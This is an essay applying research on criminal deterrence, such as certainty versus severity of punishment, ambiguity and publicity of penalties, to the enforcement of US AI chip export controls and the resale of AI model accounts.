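For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck, Sever and colleagues telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban US counties. They asked how certain, severe and swift punishment for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault or burglary was in the respondent's county, and compared the answers with actual punishment levels.

If stricter punishment deters the general public, people in counties that punish burglars more should believe that their county does so. Across the four crimes, the comparison produced 20 estimates of this link. Two were significant in the expected direction, one was significant in the opposite direction, and 17 were not significant. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about one significant result in 20, so this is very little evidence that residents notice how strict their county is.

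In *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, Kleck (2016) uses this finding to criticize economists' research on deterrence. More than 80% of the deterrence research in economics journals relies on actual punishment levels, which are weak evidence of deterrence if people's beliefs about punishment don't follow them.

Most people will never rob anyone, so they have no reason to learn the penalty for robbery. Young people and offenders estimate punishment more accurately when researchers ask about common offences such as marijuana use. Chip brokers may likewise know more about export enforcement than the public does, because it affects their livelihood.

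People's guesses about the chance of a penalty also vary sensibly with circumstances, even if they are too high or too low overall. In *Ambiguity and legal compliance*, Barnum and Nagin (2021) showed 1,147 American drivers videos of a car breaking a 70 mph limit. On average, the drivers put the chance of a ticket at 26% when the car was doing 76 mph and other traffic was passing it, and at 56% when it was doing 86 mph and passing other cars.

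Before the videos, some drivers read that budget cuts had reduced police patrols, and others read that a new governor had promised more. In the video where the car passed other traffic, the first group put the chance of a ticket at 41% and the second at 56%. But the news hardly changed what drivers intended to do. The first group put the chance that they would drive that fast at 42% and the second at 40%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

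### Learning from escape

Offenders also learn from experience. The Pathways to Desistance project followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used these data to estimate that an arrest after a single crime raised an offender's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3%, compared with escaping arrest, and that experienced offenders reacted less.

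Catching smugglers early in their careers raises their estimate of the risk more than catching them later. Suppose a new broker guesses that customs seizes 10% of shipments, and gives that guess as much weight as having seen one seizure in ten shipments. Ten successful shipments would lower the estimate to 1/20, or 5%, while a seizure of the first shipment would raise it to 2/11, or 18%. A veteran who has seen ten seizures in 100 shipments also starts at 10%, but one more seizure would raise the estimate only to 11/101, or 10.9%.

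The alleged Supermicro scheme fits this pattern. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to American authorities, the scheme grew more brazen over time, with at least $510 million of servers going to China. Rising demand could also explain the growth.

Offenders' sense of risk also seems to depend on whether other people get caught. *Direct and indirect experiential effects in an updating model*, which also uses the Pathways data, found that having relatives who broke the law without being arrested lowered an offender's perceived risk the most. Chip brokers who work through group chats presumably hear about one another's successful evasions.

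This learning makes surveys hard to interpret. Early studies found that people who had committed more crimes thought punishment less likely. Many researchers took this as evidence of deterrence, but it could equally mean that people who had got away with crimes had learned that the risk was low. *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence* (Williams and Hawkins, 1986) reports that when researchers interviewed the same people twice, past offending tended to affect beliefs about punishment more than those beliefs affected later offending.

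Small changes in belief may also have no effect. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) reports that a higher perceived risk made no difference to offending among young people who put the risk below about 30%. Between 30% and 90%, offending fell steadily as perceived risk rose. If smugglers behaved the same way, raising their estimate from 5% to 10% would not deter them, even where a calculating evader would give up. But the study followed teenagers with serious convictions, aged 16 on average when it began, and a company with lawyers may well react to a 10% risk.

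### When the risk is vague

Two brokers may both put the risk of being caught at 5%, one after watching a hundred shipments and the other by guessing. Researchers call the second broker's uncertainty about the probability "ambiguity".

In the simple model of evasion, ambiguity about the risk of punishment makes no difference. The hypothetical evader who gains 50 by escaping and loses 300 if punished expects a profit of 32.5 when the risk is 5%. If this evader instead thinks the risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the expected profit is 50 in the first case and 15 in the second, and the average is still 32.5.

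People often dislike unknown odds. In a standard experiment, they can bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls, or from one whose mixture they don't know. Most prefer the first urn, even though the two bets are worth the same on average.

The preference can reverse when a loss is likely. Barnum and Nagin describe Jeff Casey and John Scholz's laboratory study of tax evasion, in which the chance of detection was either clear or vague. Vagueness reduced cheating when the chance was around 10% and increased it when the chance was around 90%. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero can be wrong mainly by underestimating it, while someone who thinks detection is nearly certain can hope the real risk is lower. Loughran, Paternoster and colleagues (2011), in *On Ambiguity in Perceptions of Risk*, found the same reversal in a survey of college students and in the Pathways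 data.

There is better evidence that vagueness deters offending at low risk than that it encourages offending at high risk. Barnum and Nagin asked drivers to estimate their chance of getting a ticket and to rate how sure they were on a scale from one to six. Among drivers who put the chance at 18% or less, each step towards "very unsure" lowered the stated chance of speeding by 3.4 percentage points. Barnum and Nagin write that the effect reversed at higher risks, but their figures imply that each step still lowered the stated chance of speeding by 0.9 points, which is close to no effect.

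Most people who evade AI restrictions probably face a low risk of punishment, so authorities should benefit from keeping that risk hard to estimate. Loughran, Brame and colleagues suggest that police patrol unpredictably, which needs no extra officers. BIS could similarly focus its end-use checks on one country for a month without notice, then move to another. But frequent drivers were surer of their estimates, so regular smugglers may also eventually work out the odds.

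If a rule is too vague for a company to tell whether a sale is legal, the company may refuse lawful customers, but uncertainty about where inspectors will go next does little harm to honest companies.

### When publicity backfires

Publishing the true odds of arrest can encourage offending. Pickett, Loughran and Bushway (2016) surveyed 878 American adults for *Consequences of legal risk communication for sanction perception updating and white-collar criminality*. They told 309 of them, chosen at random, how often police made an arrest for various crimes, including 26 in 100 cases of fraud. Nearly half of this group said the low figures surprised them. All 878 respondents then estimated their own chance of being caught in three invented situations.

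| Offence | Estimated chance of being caught, not told the figures | Told the figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insider trading | 51% | 41% |
| Tax fraud | 62% | 56% |
| Insurance fraud | 47% | 40% |

The figures had less effect on willingness to offend. Of those who saw them, 29% admitted some chance of committing the tax fraud, compared with 24% of the others. Neither this difference nor those for the other two crimes were statistically significant. Pickett and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the information increased willingness indirectly, by lowering perceived risk.

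If chip smugglers overestimate their risk of being caught, BIS would be unwise to publish the share of smugglers it catches. It could still publicise individual arrests and the sentences that follow.

Knowing the penalty may not be enough to deter people, though. Pickett and colleagues describe a county that introduced a two-day jail sentence for drunk driving. About 60% of drivers knew of the policy, but it had no demonstrable effect on alcohol-related accidents. Well-publicised crackdowns elsewhere did reduce accidents, at least initially, but the benefits of such campaigns usually fade quickly.

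### What companies remember

*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) surveyed managers at 233 American firms. Only 42% could identify the "signal case" they were asked about, a severe penalty against another company in their industry for breaking environmental law. But 89% could recall some enforcement action against another firm, and 63% said their firm had taken some compliance-related action after hearing about such cases.

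Most of these firms already obeyed the law for other reasons. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan concluded that news of penalties mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that they were not foolish to comply. The Applied Materials settlement could have a similar effect on chipmakers, but it may do little to frighten a broker who has no procedures to check.

Matthew Johnson found a much larger effect in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). The American workplace safety agency had begun issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff. Employers just above and just below the cutoff were similar, so Johnson could isolate the effect of the publicity. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much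 as one press release did.

BIS is unlikely to get as much from a press release, because a shell company, unlike an employer with a bad safety record, has no reputation with workers and customers to protect. Distributors and data centre operators do have reputations to protect, and smugglers have to get past their checks. Trade newsletters in Singapore or Taiwan would probably reach more of these firms than a notice on an American government website.

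News of a penalty also arrives late. Most export investigations take years, so cases now under investigation may not lead to charges for several more, David Rybicki of the law firm K&L Gates told Gerut. Until then, other brokers see only that the business continues. The Justice Department also keeps many of its criminal settlements with companies secret, so would-be evaders can't learn from those penalties.

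### Warnings to online offenders

Online, the authorities can warn offenders as they offend. David Maimon and colleagues tested this in 2014 with computers set up to attract intruders. Some of the computers displayed a warning banner once an intruder got in, and the rest didn't. The team recorded 1,058 intrusions on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another. The banner shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come less often. Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for cases where people offend less without stopping. It would be useful against distillation, because a copied model improves as the copier collects more data.

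Police have also tried advertising. For a few tens of dollars a month, "booter" services flood websites or rival gamers with traffic until their connections fail. From late 2017 to mid-2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements that told people searching for these services that such attacks are illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, published in 2019, Ben Collier and colleagues found that attacks in Britain stopped growing during the campaign while attacks in the United States kept rising. This was not a randomised experiment, so something else in Britain might explain the difference. Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from well-publicised court cases. A coordinated FBI operation in December 2018, which combined arrests with website seizures, reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

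Later operations have had weaker results. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines a global campaign against booters. The first wave of seizures, in December 2022, cut attacks by 20 to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. More than half of the seized services returned, typically within a day, though with 80 to 90% fewer visitors. A second wave had little effect on the number of attacks. Police also ran fake booter websites, and online discussions suggested that customers felt less safe. A customer who can't tell a real service from a police trap faces the kind of vague risk that seems to deter people.

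AI companies could advertise to people who search for cheap access to their models. Legal threats would be less credible than in police advertisements aimed at British teenagers, whom the British police can reach, because a student in China who buys Claude from a reseller has little to fear from any court. Threatening to close the account wouldn't help much either, since it belongs to the reseller. It might work better to warn the student, truthfully, that some resellers sell their customers' conversations and secretly substitute cheaper models, since those risks don't depend on any government.

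### What charged smugglers knew

Some people charged with smuggling chips appear to have known the rule. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Matthew Kelly drafted a message in March 2024 to recruit partners for selling Nvidia systems. The message mentioned customers in China and added that "it's a banned country for distribution". Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", explaining that the reference would attract the American government's attention.

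Their alleged partner, Tommy Shad English, had also been warned. In January 2024 the company selling the servers told him by email that American companies may not sell to businesses with headquarters in China. Prosecutors say that three months later he tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a Thai company. All three men are presumed innocent.

The messages seem to show that the men knew the rule but misjudged the risk. When Kelly said that other people had already received similar information, Zheng allegedly answered that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". The published excerpts don't show what penalty they expected, but even a long sentence won't deter someone who sees no chance of being punished. Publicity about how investigators obtain chat messages might have worried these men more than publicity about prison terms.

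Insiders presumably know the rules too. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager and Supermicro employees, over illegal sales of AI servers to China. The staged inspection alleged in the American Supermicro case would make little sense if the defendants had thought the sales were legal.

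Such cases make evaders look better informed than they are. American prosecutors have to prove knowing or wilful misconduct, so they tend to charge people who left evidence that they knew the rule. People who knew less are more likely to receive a civil penalty or escape notice. Coastal PVA, the supplier whose executive told BIS that it hadn't known the law, may be one example.

People recruited to help with evasion may know the least about the rules and penalties. In one case, prosecutors allege that smugglers obtained Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own names for somebody else, according to the Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*. A straw purchaser may know only that the real customer wants privacy. The same may be true of a small reseller filling an unusually large order, or of someone paid to open an AI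 account.

Telling recruits about the penalty could deter them even if enforcement doesn't improve. Suppose the hypothetical evader above organises a scheme and pays a recruit 2 to act as the buyer, and the recruit also faces a 5% chance of losing 300. The organiser still expects a profit. The recruit expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 300, a loss of about 13, and would refuse the job if they understood the risk. A warning on the order form, in the recruit's own language, would cost almost nothing and might leave the organiser without buyers. It would deter recruits less in countries that won't punish them, because the risk to them is small.

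### How much AI companies should disclose

AI companies publish their rules on who may use their models, but not all the signals that lead them to close an account. If they published all of them, honest customers could avoid triggering them by accident and could challenge mistaken bans. Some would-be evaders might also give up once they saw how much the companies can detect, but the rest would know what to hide.

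Suppose 100 people plan to open false accounts and the company detects half of them, leaving 50 in use. If it publishes the signals it uses for detection and the remaining evaders adapt, it might detect only a fifth. Publication would then have to deter at least 38 of the 100 to leave no more than 50 false accounts in use. No warning in the research described above deterred so large a share of offenders for long, so publishing the signals seems likely to leave more false accounts in use, unless evaders already know most of the signals.

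Large resellers may already know many of the signs that lead a company to close an account, because each closure gives them a clue about what the company detected. Keeping these signs secret therefore works better against amateurs than against an organised reseller with thousands of accounts. A company could make the clues harder to interpret by closing suspicious accounts in batches some weeks after detecting them, but the evaders would keep their access in the meantime.

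The best compromise is probably to publish the rules, the consequences and examples of enforcement, and to tell banned customers which rule they broke, while keeping the exact detection signals secret. Customers should also have a way to appeal to a person who can see those signals.

Companies should also be careful about publishing totals. Anthropic's published count of suspected distillation exchanges may impress lawmakers, but a would-be distiller could take it as proof that many others are getting away with distillation. A list of resellers that had lost their access would be more discouraging.

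BIS has less choice about secrecy, because thousands of exporters have to recognise suspicious orders and the bureau has to tell them what to look for. Smugglers can read the same guidance, but exporters can still keep their follow-up questions private. In the Zheng case, the chipmaker couldn't verify the supposed Thai customer, and the sale fell through.

### Measuring awareness among AI buyers

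The studies above were about burglary, speeding, fraud, pollution and computer attacks, not AI chips or accounts. A useful survey would cover chip resellers, freight companies and data centre operators in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan. An independent university should run it, because few companies would answer BIS candidly.

The survey could describe several sales and ask which are legal. It could then ask what the maximum penalty is, how likely the authorities would be to catch the respondent's own company, and how sure the respondent is. The question about getting caught should refer to the respondent's own company because, as Williams and Hawkins note, people's estimates of their own risk tend to predict behaviour better than their estimates of other people's risk. Researchers could also ask whether respondents had heard of the Applied Materials settlement, and include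 an invented case to identify those who claim to know of cases they don't.

Few companies would admit to breaking the rules, but researchers could estimate how many do without asking them directly. They would give half the companies a list of four harmless business practices and ask only how many apply. The other half would see the same list plus a fifth practice, such as selling chips without asking who will use them. If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.3, the difference would suggest that about 20% of companies follow the fifth practice.

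BIS could test whether information changes behaviour by sending a plain summary of the rules and a recent penalty to a random half of the resellers it knows about. If 40% of resellers now ask for the final user's name, researchers would need about 780 resellers in total to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 50%. They should measure again after a year, because the effects of publicity tend to fade.

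AI companies could run an experiment more cheaply by showing a warning to a random half of accounts when they first show signs of resale, then comparing how much each half is used over the following weeks. Accounts that seem to belong to the same reseller would have to be assigned as a group, because a warning to one would influence the others. The company should also count new accounts linked to each group, since a reseller who abandons a warned account and opens another has learned about the risk but has not been deterred.

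## Whether the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty

If would-be evaders know the rules and judge the risks accurately, the government can discourage them by raising either the chance of punishment or the size of the penalty. In Becker's model of a risk-neutral evader, it hardly matters which. In the running example, where a smuggler faces a 5% chance of losing 300, doubling the penalty cuts the expected profit from 32.5 to 17.5, and doubling the chance cuts it to 15. The results differ only because a punished smuggler also loses the gain. Becker concluded that heavy penalties are the cheaper choice, but most criminologists advise raising the chance of punishment instead.

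Durlauf and Nagin make the comparison fair by holding the expected sentence constant, meaning the chance of imprisonment multiplied by the sentence length. A 10% chance of one year in prison and a 1% chance of ten years both give an expected sentence of about five weeks. If the shorter, more likely sentence deters more people, the simple model is incomplete.

### Why a likely penalty might deter more than a heavy one

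A prison sentence takes years to serve, and an impatient offender cares little about the later ones. To someone who discounts the future by 30% a year, a ten-year sentence seems only 27% worse than a five-year one, whereas doubling the chance of a five-year sentence doubles its expected weight. But impatience can't explain why the chance of punishment would matter more than its size when the penalty is a fine, because a fine due in three years loses the same fraction of its weight whether the government has doubled its size or its likelihood.

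Some people also treat a small risk as zero, and a heavier penalty can't worry them until the risk grows.

A fine also can't take more than the evader owns. A shell company with assets of 20 and a 5% chance of being fined expects to lose 1, whether the fine is 300 or 600. Doubling the chance to 10% doubles the expected loss to 2, but that still won't deter anyone who hopes to gain 50. Prosecutors can avoid this limit by charging the people behind the company, who can go to prison however little they own.

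The criminologist Daniel Nagin offers another explanation in *Deterrence*, which is that being caught can hurt more than the sentence. Friends and employers may shun someone who has been arrested, whatever a court later decides, and a company under indictment may lose its bank account and its suppliers. Suppose that 200 of the smuggler's loss of 300 comes from this disgrace and 100 from the fine. Doubling the fine would raise the expected loss by a third, but doubling the chance of being caught would double it.

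Officials may also be reluctant to impose a very heavy penalty. British courts passed many death sentences in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, but the authorities seldom carried them out. Roodman (2017) reports in *The impacts of incarceration on crime* that the researcher H. Laurence Ross used this example to explain why harsher drink-driving laws had disappointed their supporters. Washington's decision to hold back DeepSeek's listing looks similar.

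Impatience and limited funds would not affect a rich, patient company, but it might still fear losing its customers.

### What research on ordinary crime has found

Reviews of the research have for decades supported the view that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. Von Hirsch, Bottoms and colleagues (1999), in *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity*, examined British and American studies and found that crime was consistently lower where conviction was more likely, while the link between crime and the severity of sentences was considerably weaker.

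Entorf reports that, in a review of 20 earlier studies, a 10% rise in the probability of punishment typically went with about 7% less crime, and a 10% rise in severity with about 4% less. If those ratios held for large changes, doubling the probability of punishment would cut crime by 38%, and doubling the penalty would cut it by 24%. Certainty would clearly matter more, but governments would still have reason to consider severity.

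However, many of the older studies can't establish cause and effect. Researchers often measured certainty as convictions divided by recorded crimes. If the police record more burglaries one year but the courts convict the same number of burglars, recorded crime goes up and measured certainty goes down, even if no burglar has noticed a change in the risk. More recent studies therefore look for changes in policing or sentencing that had nothing to do with the crime rate.

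Nagin, restating a 2013 review, concludes that almost all the good evidence that certainty of punishment deters crime is about the chance of arrest. The evidence doesn't show whether convicting or imprisoning a larger share of the people already caught would deter anyone. This conclusion is narrower than the version people usually quote.

Much of this evidence comes from sudden changes in policing. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire police force of occupied Denmark. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. During terror alerts in Washington in 2002 and 2003, police presence around the National Mall reportedly rose by half, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

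Nagin thinks policing deters crime mostly through the visible presence of officers, which prevents crimes before they happen, and doubts that better investigations afterwards raise the risk of arrest much. This is discouraging for export enforcement, because a BIS agent who traces a shipment two years later is investigating after the fact. The closest equivalents to police patrols are a supplier's compliance department and location checks on the chip, because a smuggler has to get past them while the scheme is still under way.

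The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, puts the point more strongly in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". That can't be literally true, since people mostly fear being caught because of what follows.

An experiment in New Jersey shows how much the consequence matters, since a threat of jail roughly tripled full payment of court debts. Researchers randomly assigned 198 people on probation, who owed such debts and could afford to pay them, to three groups. In the group that probation officers treated as usual, 13% eventually paid in full. In the group that received a formal notice threatening jail for not paying, 39% did. The third group received the notice along with community service and help finding work, and 34% paid in full, which was not detectably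 different from the result with the notice alone.

That is a large effect, but the courts already knew who these people were, how much they owed and where to find them. A regulator has similar information about an AI developer that has registered with it, but not about a smuggler working through a shell company.

### Evidence that longer sentences deter

California's 1994 three-strikes law imposed 25 years to life for a third felony if the first two were serious or violent. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared people who had two "strikes" with people who had been tried twice for such crimes but were convicted of a lesser offense the second time. Those with two strikes were arrested 15 to 20% less often after release, depending on the estimate.

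The effect is small for such a large increase in punishment. By Roodman's calculation, the law roughly quadrupled the expected sentence, from about five years to 22, so each 10% increase in the sentence reduced arrests by about 1.2%. Roodman obtained the original data and found further problems. People with two strikes had 7.6 earlier arrests on average and the comparison group had 8.5, so the first group may have been less inclined to crime from the start. The difference in arrest rates after the law also came almost entirely from drug offences. For the major crimes the FBI tracks, the two groups' arrest rates differed by 0.3%.

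Roodman wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, which already funded efforts to reduce imprisonment, so he had some reason to welcome this result. But other evidence supports it. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drink-driving in 1950 without an obvious fall in accidents. Young people in Florida don't commit noticeably less crime when they turn 18, although adult courts punish them much more severely.

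The best evidence that the size of the penalty matters comes from Italy. In 2006 its parliament suspended up to three years of most prisoners' sentences and released about 22,000 people on one day. Any of them who committed another serious enough crime within five years would have to serve the suspended time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime because one had entered prison later.

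*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that each extra month of suspended sentence lowered the chance of returning to crime within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, or 1.3%. It estimated that raising the expected sentence by half would reduce reoffending by about 35%, several times the effect in California. But people with long original sentences did not seem to be deterred.

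Under the pardon, prisoners with more suspended time had also spent less time in prison. If prison makes people more likely to offend, that alone could explain the result. Roodman's best guess is still that deterrence explains much of it, perhaps because the threat was so personal, since each prisoner knew exactly how many suspended months they faced.

BIS can threaten companies in the same way. It sometimes suspends an order denying a company export privileges, as it did with the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, and imposes the order only if the company offends again. The Italian evidence suggests that this could work on a company BIS has already caught, but it gives no reason to expect a similar effect on companies that have never dealt with BIS.

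Heavy penalties can also make offenders more dangerous. *Lethal effects of three strikes* (Marvell and Moody, 2001) found that the 24 states with three-strikes laws had 10 to 12% more homicides in the short run and 23 to 29% more in the long run. It suggests that a few criminals killed victims and witnesses to avoid a life sentence. Chip smugglers are unlikely to kill witnesses, but a company that discovers an illegal sale may be less willing to report it if the penalty could ruin the company. BIS depends partly on such voluntary disclosures, so it has to penalize companies that come forward much less than those that don't.

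### Swift punishment in Hawaii

Researchers have studied the speed of punishment (celerity) much less than its certainty or severity. The best-known programme that relied on speed is HOPE, which Judge Steven Alm designed in Hawaii after noticing that people on probation could fail ten drug tests before anyone told the court. Participants had to phone a hotline every morning to learn whether they had a test that day. Anyone who failed went to jail almost at once, but only briefly.

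HOPE seemed to work well in a randomised trial with 493 people. After a year, participants had failed far fewer drug tests and spent about half as many days in jail or prison as people on ordinary probation. The US Justice Department then paid for trials elsewhere, and Roodman compares these with the original.

| Place | Follow-up | Arrested on ordinary probation | Arrested under HOPE or a copy of it |
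| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawaii | 12 months | 47% | 21% |
| Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas | 650 days | 44% | 40% |
| Delaware | 18 months | 56% | 53% |

Neither difference outside Hawaii was statistically significant, and the copies of the programme didn't clearly reduce convictions either. Even in Hawaii, the gap in arrests had shrunk to five percentage points after 76 months, although by then a third of the comparison group had also joined the programme.

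Poor execution doesn't fully explain the results at the new sites, where most violations led to a hearing within a week and usually to a sanction within three days after that. Alm blamed departures from the original design, while Mark Kleiman, who had helped evaluate HOPE in Hawaii, thought the design was too rigid for local conditions. Whoever is right, a government can't count on swift and certain punishment to work everywhere.

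Many people in these trials were addicted to drugs, so they may have found it hard to comply whatever the threat, whereas a chip distributor can comply by refusing an order. The failures are therefore weaker evidence about companies than about probation, but they leave little support for the idea that AI companies would deter evaders just by closing accounts faster.

### The Danish tax experiment

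Tax evasion is a better comparison, because it takes planning and hides a fact from the government. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment, run with the Danish tax authority, on more than 40,000 taxpayers. In the first year, the authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves. Some letters said that the authority would certainly audit the recipient's next return, and others said that the chance was one in two.

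The audits showed that evasion depended mainly on whether a third party had reported the income to the authority. Danish employers report wages directly, and banks report interest. The authority fills in these amounts on the tax return before the taxpayer sees it, so hiding a salary means changing a figure the authority already has. Taxpayers evaded tax on well under 1% of such income. They failed to report about 40% of the income that no third party reported, which included most earnings from self-employment. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, the overall rate of evasion was only about 2%.

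People whom the tax authority had audited declared more of the income that third parties did not report the following year than people it had not audited. Letters threatening an audit had a similar effect, which was larger when the audit was certain. Neither audits nor letters changed how much people declared of the income that third parties did report, because they were already declaring almost all of it. A higher tax rate, which makes evasion more profitable, increased evasion only slightly.

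In the study, Danes seem mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on their taxes. Ordinary audits reach few taxpayers, but third-party reports let a computer check everyone, so the chance of detection is close to 100% without an inspector's visit.

### Making sellers and cloud companies report

Exporters must now file monthly reports on some chip sales, much as employers report wages, and a government could also require cloud companies to report their large customers. But several features of the Danish system would be hard to copy.

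An employer has little to gain by hiding wages from the tax authority, because it deducts them from its own taxable profit. A large firm also can't safely make a secret agreement with one employee, because too many people see the payroll. A data centre operator, however, may depend on the customer it is supposed to report, and a few managers could agree not to report the customer and keep that agreement secret.

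Danish taxpayers also have a personal number that appears on every report. Chips have serial numbers, but a customer can register a new company within days, and reports that name the wrong owner will still match each other. The Danish tax authority can also punish an employer that lies. BIS has much less power over a foreign data centre, though it can threaten the operator's supply of chips.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them and other people check their work. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat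 some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

Governments could do the same with customer checks at data centres. Operators would pay into a fund, and an agency would choose the auditors. This would cost more than letting operators vouch for themselves, but far less than sending government inspectors to every data centre.

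Evasion would probably move to sellers that report nothing. In Denmark, tax evasion was concentrated among the self-employed, and the equivalent for chips is small resellers several steps down the supply chain from Nvidia. Requiring only the largest cloud companies to report would improve their records but wouldn't show how much evasion remained elsewhere.

### Inspections and fines for companies

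Evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters offenders is less clear in research on corporate crime than in research on policing. In the meta-analysis *What Works?*, Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016) combined 58 studies of ways to deter corporate crime. They looked separately at new laws, punishments, and inspections and other actions by regulators. In most cases, they could not show that any of these worked alone. Only combinations of several measures consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. The researchers recommend regular inspections together with education and cooperation.

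Studies of pollution, where researchers can measure what each factory emits, are more encouraging. Benoît Laplante and Paul Rilstone (1996) found that inspections of pulp and paper mills in Quebec, and the threat of inspections, each reduced emissions by about 28%. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) found that in the year after a state fined an American mill, violations in that state fell by about two-thirds. The fine affected other mills almost as strongly as the one that paid it. Warnings and other non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect.

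So for these companies, as for the probationers in New Jersey, detection deterred violations mainly when a serious penalty followed. The mills were also unusually easy to deter because they couldn't move, had to report their own discharges regularly, and faced the same regulator every year.

More inspections don't always help much. In another experiment in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer of the worst polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. BIS would likewise probably catch more smugglers by letting experienced officers choose where to go, though it would need some random checks to estimate how much evasion they miss.

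### When a fine becomes a price

A small penalty can be worse than none. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge parents 10 shekels, then about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled. There was no such change at the other four centres. When the six centres dropped the fine after three months, parents kept arriving late.

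Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned the teacher's time into something they could buy. They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. Before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the fine that the consequence was $3.

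Either could happen with export controls. Kessler's remark that businesses had treated the controls as a cost of doing business suggests that some already saw the fines as a price. The maximum fine, twice the sale's value, is much larger than 10 shekels, but a company that knows a fine is the worst it will face can still compare it with its profits. Losing export licences or having managers imprisoned is harder to budget for. AI companies should be careful too, because a provider that let resellers pay a fee to reopen a banned account would be selling them access.

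### Obedience without fear

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, accepts that the risk of punishment affects behaviour but thinks governments overrate it. In one body of research on drug laws, people's estimates of the risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. Tyler argues that people obey mainly when they think an authority is entitled to make the rule, and that they judge this more by whether the procedure was fair than by whether they like the outcome. They want officials to hear their side, apply the rules consistently and explain their decisions.

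If Tyler is right, a government that relies on threats of heavy penalties can lose people's trust. Fewer of them then cooperate, and the government concludes that it needs harsher threats. Fair treatment may prevent this. In a recent trial, police officers trained in fair procedure patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while residents' opinion of the police improved.

The Danish experiment fits this account poorly. Danes generally trust their government, yet they failed to report about 40% of the income that only they knew about. But they did report the rest, although few could have expected an audit. A sense of duty probably explains some of that, but it wasn't enough to replace the wage reports.

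American AI restrictions have often fallen short of Tyler's standards. The government suspended foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos without publishing its reasons, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. BIS now says that some chip rentals were always illegal, although companies had relied on its own guidance. A compliance officer in Singapore could reasonably conclude that the rules depend on the US government's priorities at the time, and do no more than the law requires. That would hurt enforcement, because BIS needs compliance officers to report suspicious orders that it would never find by itself.

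Most Chinese buyers, however, presumably reject the idea that the United States has the right to decide which computers they use, and fairer hearings at BIS won't change their minds.

### From street crime and tax to AI restrictions

Chip smugglers plan ahead and want money, which makes them more like tax evaders than like people who commit violence in anger. Entorf describes a compilation of about 700 studies in which sanctions most often appeared to deter speeding, tax evasion, serious theft and fraud. That is encouraging, but drug dealing ranked near the bottom, and the typical study of it found no effect, even though drug dealers also plan ahead and want money. This may be because a new dealer soon replaces one who has quit or gone to prison. New brokers may replace deterred ones in the same way as long as Chinese companies pay well for smuggled chips.

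Severity may matter more to these brokers than to the offenders in most studies. Someone who sets up companies in two countries and waits months for a shipment is probably more patient than a burglar, and so more concerned about the later years of a sentence. But Nagin reads the evidence as showing that extra punishment deters less as sentences get longer, and the maximum for export violations is already 20 years, so raising it to 30 would probably achieve little. Laboratories that carry out distillation, however, have so far faced no legal penalty, and a moderate one that officials actually imposed could have a much larger effect.

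The pollution studies are the best available guide to deterring established companies. Like a paper mill, a server maker or a large data centre has an address, records and future business to lose, so inspections backed by real fines should deter it. The comparison is weakest on detection, because a regulator can measure what comes out of a mill's pipe, but a server shipped to Malaysia with false papers looks the same as one with accurate papers.

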